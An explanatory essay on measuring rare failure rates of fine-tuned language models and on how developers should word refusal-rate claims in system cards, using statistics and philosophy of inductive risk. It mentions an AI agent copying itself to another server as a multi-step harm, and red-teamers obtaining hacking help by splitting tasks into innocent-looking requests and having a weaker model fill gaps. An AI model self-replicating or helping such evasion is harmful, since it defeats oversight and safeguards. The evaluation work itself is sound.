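Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use the model's own safety training to make failures common. Their method needs two versions of a model, one from before the training (the base model) and one from after it (the tuned model). At each step, both versions assign a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. ALE combines them into an altered model:

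log p_α = log p_base + α × (log p_base − log p_tuned) + a constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the base model. Positive values go beyond the base model, in the opposite direction from the training. If the training cut the odds of an unsafe word from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, an α of 1 raises them to 1 in 100 and an α of 2 to 1 in 10.

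The next step in ALE is to choose α, which sets how far the model is altered. If α is too low, the altered model rarely fails. If it is too high, nearly every response is a failure, and the failure rate stops rising in a regular way. ALE finds a suitable value by generating a few responses at each of many settings and measuring how far they have moved from the base model. This doesn't require labeling the responses as failures or refusals.

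At the chosen setting, α*, the researchers generate 1,024 responses and label them all. The share of failures gives the rate there, P*. The failures also show how steeply the rate changes with α. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the failing responses, so its proportional rate of change, s, is the average of theirs, which ALE can calculate from the token probabilities. If the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line, the rate at any other setting β is

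P(β) = P* × exp((β − α*) × s)

In the researchers' main example, the model must write code that compares two secret passwords without leaking information through the time the comparison takes. At an α of 4.5, it failed 124 times in 1,024. If the slope s were 1.8, the tuned model, 5.5 steps away, would have a failure rate of about six in a million. If s were 10 percent lower, that estimate would be 2.7 times as high.

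The researchers tested ALE on 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000, that they had also measured by direct counting, which can take hundreds of thousands of responses. ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of the direct counts in 37 of the 41. On longer pieces of code, one estimate was about eight times too low and another five times too high. Importance sampling was more accurate than ALE on short expressions, where each failure took the same form. In one longer task, however, its estimate was almost 80 times too low because the altered model had missed the relevant failures.

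An estimate that is off by a factor of three is useless for deciding whether a model fails 1 or 0.5 percent of the time, but it can distinguish one failure in 100,000 from one in 1,000. The evidence so far comes from one small model, Qwen3-8B, writing short pieces of insecure code in response to fixed prompts, so it does not show that the method works for refusals. ALE also needs the token probabilities of both versions, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually don't have. The straight line it relies on is an observed pattern that might not hold elsewhere, so its estimates lack the guarantee of a confidence bound.

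### Forecasting the worst prompt

ALE estimates the failure rate on prompts that the developer already has. Users will send many others, and a few of those may be much more likely to produce a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues address this problem by estimating each test prompt's probability of producing the harmful behaviour, even when that probability is too small for a failure to appear in ordinary testing. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts increases.

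For example, the worst of 100 prompts might have a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the worst of 1,000 might have a one-in-100,000 chance, and the worst of 10,000 might have a one-in-10,000 chance. If this pattern continued, the worst of a million prompts would fail once in 100 attempts. A developer who had tested only 10,000 prompts, once each, would probably have seen no failures.

Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict harmful behaviour at up to 1,000 times the number of prompts tested. The method assumes that unseen extreme prompts follow the same pattern as those already seen, and that users' prompts come from the same population as the test prompts. The second assumption fails if an attacker invents a new kind of jailbreak.

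### Tasks with several steps

Some harms require a model to succeed at several steps in a row. For instance, an AI agent trying to copy itself to another computer might have to rent a server, install software and start a new copy. Complete successes may be too rare to observe, so evaluators often start the agent at each step separately and count how often it completes that step.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculate what such a test can show about an agent that keeps trying. They use a published 2024 evaluation in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten attempts at each of four steps. If the four steps are equally hard, a model that failed all 40 attempts could still have a success rate as high as 8.8 percent at each step, the upper limit at 97.5 percent confidence.

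The risk then depends on what the agent loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the start, it has to succeed four times in a row, which has a probability of 0.088⁴, or about one in 16,600. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, with any number of failures in between. For a chance of completing the task of at most 1 percent, the same 40 trials support:

- 169 attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the start (185 with a more exact computer-assisted calculation)
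- 10 attempts if the agent keeps its progress.

An attempt is one try at one step. To limit the chance of success to one in 10,000 over a million attempts, evaluators would need about 1,200 clean trials if a failed attempt erases all progress, but about 16 million if it erases none. This difference grows with the number of attempts.

People who misuse a chatbot usually keep their progress, because a refusal doesn't erase the answers they already have. If someone needs four pieces of harmful help and the model independently fails to refuse 1 percent of requests, they will need about 400 requests on average. If each refusal made them start over, they would need about 100 million.

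These calculations assume that the agent's chance of success at each step in real use, whatever has happened before, is no higher than in the test. The trials do not check this. The assumption could fail if the agent learns from its mistakes or finds a shortcut around a step. It could also fail if the steps share a weakness, such as a single jailbreak that works on all four. An attacker who found that jailbreak would get through them together, and multiplying the four probabilities would greatly understate the risk. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cite earlier research in which estimates built from separate steps understated how often agents completed whole tasks.

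## What a developer may assert

Developers already publish refusal rates close to 99 percent. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, gives two rates for single harmful requests, with margins of error: 94.67 percent (± 0.73) without a system prompt and 99.53 percent (± 0.08) on claude.ai. The table gives neither the number of prompts nor the meaning of "±".

### What the margins imply

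A margin of error carries information about the size of the test. If the responses were independent and Anthropic used the normal approximation, then

n = z² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the observed failure rate and d is the margin. The value of z is 1.96 if "±" marks a 95 percent interval, and 1 if it marks one standard error, the typical distance between an observed rate and the true one.

| Result on single harmful requests | Responses, if ± is a 95 percent margin | Responses, if ± is one standard error |
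|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, no system prompt: 94.67 ± 0.73 | 3,600 | 950 |
| Fable 5, no system prompt: 96.94 ± 0.21 | 26,000 | 6,700 |
| Opus 5, no system prompt: 96.34 ± 0.16 | 53,000 | 14,000 |
| Fable 5.1, claude.ai: 99.53 ± 0.08 | 28,000 | 7,300 |

Anthropic pools results with a model's "thinking" on and off when users can choose either, which would double the count for some models. That may be why Opus 5 seems to have given twice as many responses as Fable 5. Pooling does not explain why the count for Fable 5.1 is nearly eight times as high on claude.ai as without a system prompt. Anthropic may have used fewer prompts in one setting, or calculated one margin differently, for instance by allowing for related prompts. Readers can't tell which without the counts.

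This uncertainty matters little for the claim "at least 99 percent". The rate without a system prompt is far below 99 percent on either reading of "±". The rate on claude.ai stays above 99 percent even if "±" is only one standard error, every prompt appeared in all seven test languages, and the seven versions always got the same verdict. Under those pessimistic assumptions, the 95 percent margin would be about 0.41 points, which puts the lower end at 99.1 percent. Only much stronger clustering, or a grader that missed many failures, would undermine the claim for this mix of test prompts.

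The test may understate the product's safety. Anthropic graded conservatively, so it flagged many responses that discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. It also ran the test without the real-time monitoring it uses in production.

### Checking a margin against its count

For one test in the same card, Anthropic does give the number of prompts. It sent the model 300 election-related prompts that broke its rules, and reports a harmless rate of 99.67 percent (± 0.66) without a system prompt. One failure in 300 gives that rate, and the standard formula for a 95 percent margin, with a small correction for estimating the spread from the sample, gives 0.66. The same calculation gives the 0.93 margin that Anthropic reports for Fable 5, which wrongly refused two of 300 harmless election prompts (0.67 percent). The "±" in this test therefore almost certainly means a 95 percent margin.

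The published interval of 99.01 to 100.33 percent has an impossible upper end, and its lower end makes the result appear to support "at least 99 percent". The exact interval, calculated from the count, is 98.2 to 99.99 percent. With one failure, a developer needs 473 trials to support the claim with 95 percent confidence, and this test had 300.

On claude.ai, the model had no failures on the 300 prompts. The claim needs a test of at least 299 trials with no failures at all, so a single failure would have left it unsupported.

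### Perfect scores without margins

Anthropic prints no margin of error next to a score of 100 percent. In its table of single-turn child safety results, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 all score 100 percent without a system prompt, while Fable 5.1 scores 99.90 percent (± 0.15), a range that again extends above 100. The perfect scores probably have no margin because the normal approximation gives a margin of zero when there are no failures.

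Leaving out the margin of error matters most in small tests. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm on claude.ai, Fable 5 behaved appropriately 100 percent of the time and Fable 5.1 did so 94 percent of the time (± 7). The margins in the table are consistent with about 50 conversations per model. If a model passes all 50, its developer can claim only that the failure rate is at most 5.8 percent, or about one conversation in 17. So although Fable 5's score is listed without a margin, its true failure rate could be close to the 6 percent observed for Fable 5.1.

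Fable 5.1 failed in three of its 50 conversations, and the other model failed in none of its 50. If both models had the same failure rate, three failures would all fall on Fable 5.1 about 12 percent of the time. Someone comparing "100 percent" with "94 percent" would probably assume the evidence was stronger than that.

### What earlier disclosures left out

Kaur reviewed nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025. They gave exact counts of both failures and trials for only one harm rate. None described how far the results depended on each other. Kaur calls the review preliminary and plans to publish the full audit separately.

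The review also predates the current system cards. The election test of Fable 5.1 would be a second example of a rate whose numerator and denominator can be recovered, but it still has no figure for how similar the 300 prompts are.

To close the gap, Kaur proposes a template of 22 fields, which a developer would complete for each category of harm before using a clean result to argue that a model is safe. Some of the fields are simple counts, such as the number of trials, failures and responses per prompt. Others are calculated from the counts, including an upper confidence bound and a likelihood ratio. The election result on claude.ai shows how far a good published figure gets:

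| Field | Fable 5.1, election prompts on claude.ai |
|---|---|
| Trial unit | One prompt |
| Trials | 300 |
| Failures | 0 |
| Responses per prompt | Apparently one |
| Correlation between related prompts | Not given with the result |
| 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate | 0.99 percent |
| Likelihood ratio, failure rate of 0.5 percent against 1 percent | 4.5 to 1 |
| How often the same test catches a model known to be unsafe | Not given with the result |
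| Similarity to requests in real use | Based on patterns in real use, with no measured distance |

Deciding what counts as one trial takes the most care when people do the testing. Anthropic reports that one outside company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to get hacking help from Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests. The testers worked through a limited set of tasks and adjusted as they went, so in Kaur's terms they ran a small number of campaigns. The upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.05 percent only if the requests were independent prompts and none produced a failure.

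The number of failures also depends on the definition. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks, but Anthropic's policy allowed the help given in all of them. In one, the model found and patched the vulnerability, and in the other ten the testers had split the task into requests that looked defensive or educational. In four cases the testers still got a working exploit by having a weaker model supply the missing steps. The test had 11 failures if every candidate break counts, 4 if only those that led to a working exploit count, and 0 if only policy violations count.

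Kaur argues that a laboratory running the test already has the data for every field in the template. This is true of the counts, which take no extra work to publish, but too optimistic for some other fields, such as how often the test catches an unsafe model and how closely the prompts resemble real attacks. A developer who can't fill in those fields should still publish the rest.

The template also has a field for the strongest claim the results support, and Kaur ranks the possible claims by strength. Suppose an unsafe model fails 1 percent of the time and an acceptable one 0.5 percent. After 138 clean trials, the developer may say that the evidence doubles the odds in favour of the acceptable model, and after 458, that it multiplies them by ten. Refusals on all 520 AdvBench prompts would support both claims. If the unsafe rate were 0.01 percent, the same 520 refusals would support only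 an upper bound of one failure in 174 requests. Kaur thinks the developer should publish that bound instead of announcing that the test found no harmful outputs.

### What official rules require

Anthropic says its safety reporting has to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Neither prescribes a sample size for a refusal rate.

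The European code, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers are expected to define in advance how much risk they will accept and to run scientifically rigorous evaluations, with results that are valid within the test, apply outside it and can be reproduced. They choose the number of trials and the confidence level themselves. The chapter covers severe, large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons, so it is less relevant to an overall refusal rate that also covers lock-picking and insults.

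California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish summaries of how they assessed catastrophic risks. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that overstates its refusal rate for requests about nerve agents might therefore face legal trouble that it wouldn't face for overstating the rate for requests about lock-picking. The law doesn't define what makes a percentage misleading.

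NIST's statistical work on AI testing goes into more detail, but it is guidance that American developers are free to ignore. For now, developers decide for themselves how much evidence a 99 percent claim needs.

### The cost of being wrong

Philosophers of science disagreed in the 1950s about whether evidence alone can determine when to accept a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that it cannot. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when it is strong enough. Rudner argued that this depends on how serious a mistake would be. In his example, the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison requires stronger evidence than the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

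By this argument, a developer who asserts "at least 99 percent" makes a value judgement as well as a statistical one. Refusals in all of 299 tests may be enough evidence for requests about picking locks but too little for requests about nerve agents, even though the arithmetic is the same.

Carl Hempel (1960) made a similar case in *Science and Human Values*, where he described the chance of accepting a false hypothesis as an inductive risk. For example, a laboratory checking a batch of vaccine could approve or reject a safe batch, or approve or reject a contaminated one. Test results help the laboratory judge how likely each outcome is, but not how much worse it is to infect patients than to throw away good vaccine. Any rule for approving batches implies a judgment about that.

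Hempel thought that the harm a contaminated vaccine would do is a reason to demand more evidence of its safety, but not evidence that the batch is contaminated. Likewise, the horror of a nerve agent attack doesn't raise the probability that a model will help with one. He also thought that in pure research, where no practical decision depends on the result, the relevant values are the aims of science itself, such as reliable and systematic knowledge.

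### Leaving acceptance to others

Richard Jeffrey (1956) replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require weighing how serious a mistake would be. He concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, but should report how probable each one is and let other people act on the probabilities.

His main reason was that one hypothesis can matter to many different decisions, each with its own consequences of error. Suppose a developer has found a 5 percent probability that a model fails more than 1 percent of the time. A company that runs a homework website might consider this good enough, while a chemical supplier that wants the model to answer customers' questions might not. If the developer announces only that it accepts the 99 percent claim, it has applied one standard of evidence for both customers,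 and at least one would have chosen differently. If it reports the 5 percent probability, each customer can decide for itself.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5 percent, and so has still made a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief in a hypothesis is different from accepting a second hypothesis about that degree of belief. His answer works for an idealised Bayesian whose probabilities are already settled, but it is less convincing for a developer who had to choose a prior, a set of prompts and a grader before calculating a probability.

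The philosopher Heather Douglas developed this objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She discusses a study of whether dioxin causes cancer, in which several groups of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and counted different numbers of tumours. Someone had to decide how to classify the borderline slides, and the harm of missing a tumour was a reason to count them as tumours. Refusal tests have borderline cases too. When Anthropic chose to flag responses that discouraged drug use but went into procedural detail, it accepted more false alarms to see more kinds of failure. This choice is sensible, but it depends on a judgement about how bad each kind of error is, and it affects the percentage before anybody calculates a probability.

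Jeffrey's division of labour is still a good model for a system card, if the developer also publishes choices like these. Some reporting schemes already follow it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which compiles published test results for language models, deliberately omits any judgment of whether a score is good enough, because that depends on the use and the jurisdiction.

A developer has to decide for itself whether to release the model. It can first report the evidence, then separately explain why that evidence was enough for release.

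### A rule for release

Kaur proposes that a developer release a model only if the posterior odds that it is unsafe are at most 1/L. The loss ratio L is the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from needlessly delaying a safe one.

If "unsafe" means a failure rate above 1 percent, and the assessor starts from the uniform prior, the rule gives these requirements:

| Releasing an unsafe model is worse than a needless delay by a factor of | Highest acceptable probability that the model is unsafe | Clean trials needed |
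|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 68 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 238 |
| 19 | 5% | 298 |
| 100 | 1% | 459 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 687 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 916 |

The third row shows the conventional 95 percent standard. A developer who releases a model as soon as the claim is 95 percent probable acts as if a wrong release were 19 times as bad as a needless delay. Few developers would defend using that same ratio for requests about lock-picking and requests about nerve agents.

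The number of trials needed rises slowly, by about 229 for each tenfold increase in L. More serious harms need far more testing mainly because they require a stricter limit than 1 percent.

An assessor with a different prior can use the same rule in another form. If O is the prior odds that the model is unsafe, the results have to multiply those odds by a factor of at most

τ = 1 / (L × O)

Suppose L is 100, an unsafe model fails 1 percent of the time, and a safe one fails 0.5 percent of the time. An assessor who starts with a 20 percent probability that the model is unsafe has prior odds of 1 to 4, so τ is 0.04. The assessor needs 639 clean trials to reach τ, compared with 915 when starting from even odds.

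The rule's weakness is that it treats all unsafe models alike. It assigns the same loss to a model that fails 1.1 percent of the time as to one that fails half the time, and no loss to one that fails 0.9 percent of the time. A fuller calculation would multiply the expected failure rate by the number of harmful requests and the harm from each failure. With a uniform prior and 298 trials without a failure, the expected failure rate is 1 in 300, or about 3,300 harmful answers per million harmful requests. If the harm from those answers would outweigh the benefit of release, the developer should wait, even though the model has met the 95 percent standard.

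The rule is also useful only if the developer fixes L, the limit and the prior before seeing the results. Otherwise the developer can choose values that justify the decision it wanted. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a related complaint about the system card for the next Fable model, which Anthropic released on 9 November. He agrees that the model has not reached Anthropic's next danger level for biology, but asks what higher test results would have changed that conclusion.

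### One result in several wordings

Suppose a developer plans 500 trials in advance and draws 500 single harmful requests at random from a large, documented collection in English. The model answers each request once. Two people read every response and find one failure.

The observed refusal rate is 99.8 percent. With one failure, 473 trials are enough to support "at least 99 percent" with 95 percent confidence, so the developer may assert it for requests of this kind. Under the uniform prior, the probability that the claim is true is about 96 percent.

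Several tempting descriptions of this result go too far:

| Overstated wording | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "The model refuses 99.8 percent of harmful requests." | This is the observed rate. The exact 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from 98.9 to 99.99 percent. |
| "Testing proved that the model refuses at least 99 percent of harmful requests." | A model with a much higher failure rate could produce the same result by chance. |
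| "There is a 95 percent probability that the model refuses at least 99 percent." | The 95 percent describes how often the method gives a correct bound. A probability for this model requires a prior, which the developer has to state. |
| "Fewer than 1 in 100 harmful requests from our users will succeed." | The developer sampled a collection of prompts. Users may send a different mix, and attackers will retry and reword. |

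Other descriptions are true but tell the reader almost nothing:

| Uninformative wording | What else it would fit |
|---|---|
| "The model refused the vast majority of harmful requests." | A refusal rate of 90 percent |
| "We found no significant evidence that the failure rate exceeds 1 percent." | Six failures in 300 trials, or a test of only ten prompts |
| "The model's refusals were in line with its predecessor's." | Two models that both fail often |
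| "We calculated a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate." | Any test of any size, since the bound could be 1 percent or 60 percent |

Real system cards contain phrases of this kind, especially in their summaries. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 "maintained high harmless response rates", and its later card for Opus 5.5 describes the single-turn rate as "slightly lower" than that of Opus 5. Such phrases are fine when they introduce a table of results, but if a journalist or a customer repeats them without the table, readers cannot tell whether "high" means 95 percent or 99.9.

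A developer could defend this short statement: "The model failed to refuse 1 of 500 harmful requests drawn at random from our test collection. With 95 percent confidence, it refuses at least 99 percent of such requests."

In a system card, the developer has room to state the conditions as well: "In November 2026 we tested this version of the model, with the system prompt used on our website and without additional filters. We drew 500 single requests in English at random from the collection described below, a number we fixed in advance, and sampled one response to each. Two people read every response and counted any substantive harmful help, even partial, as a failure. They found one failure. If their verdicts are correct, the failure rate on requests from this collection is at most 0.95 percent, with 95 percent confidence. We ran no other tests on this collection. We have not measured how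 closely it resembles the requests our users send, and the result does not cover long conversations, other languages or people who keep rewording a request after a refusal."
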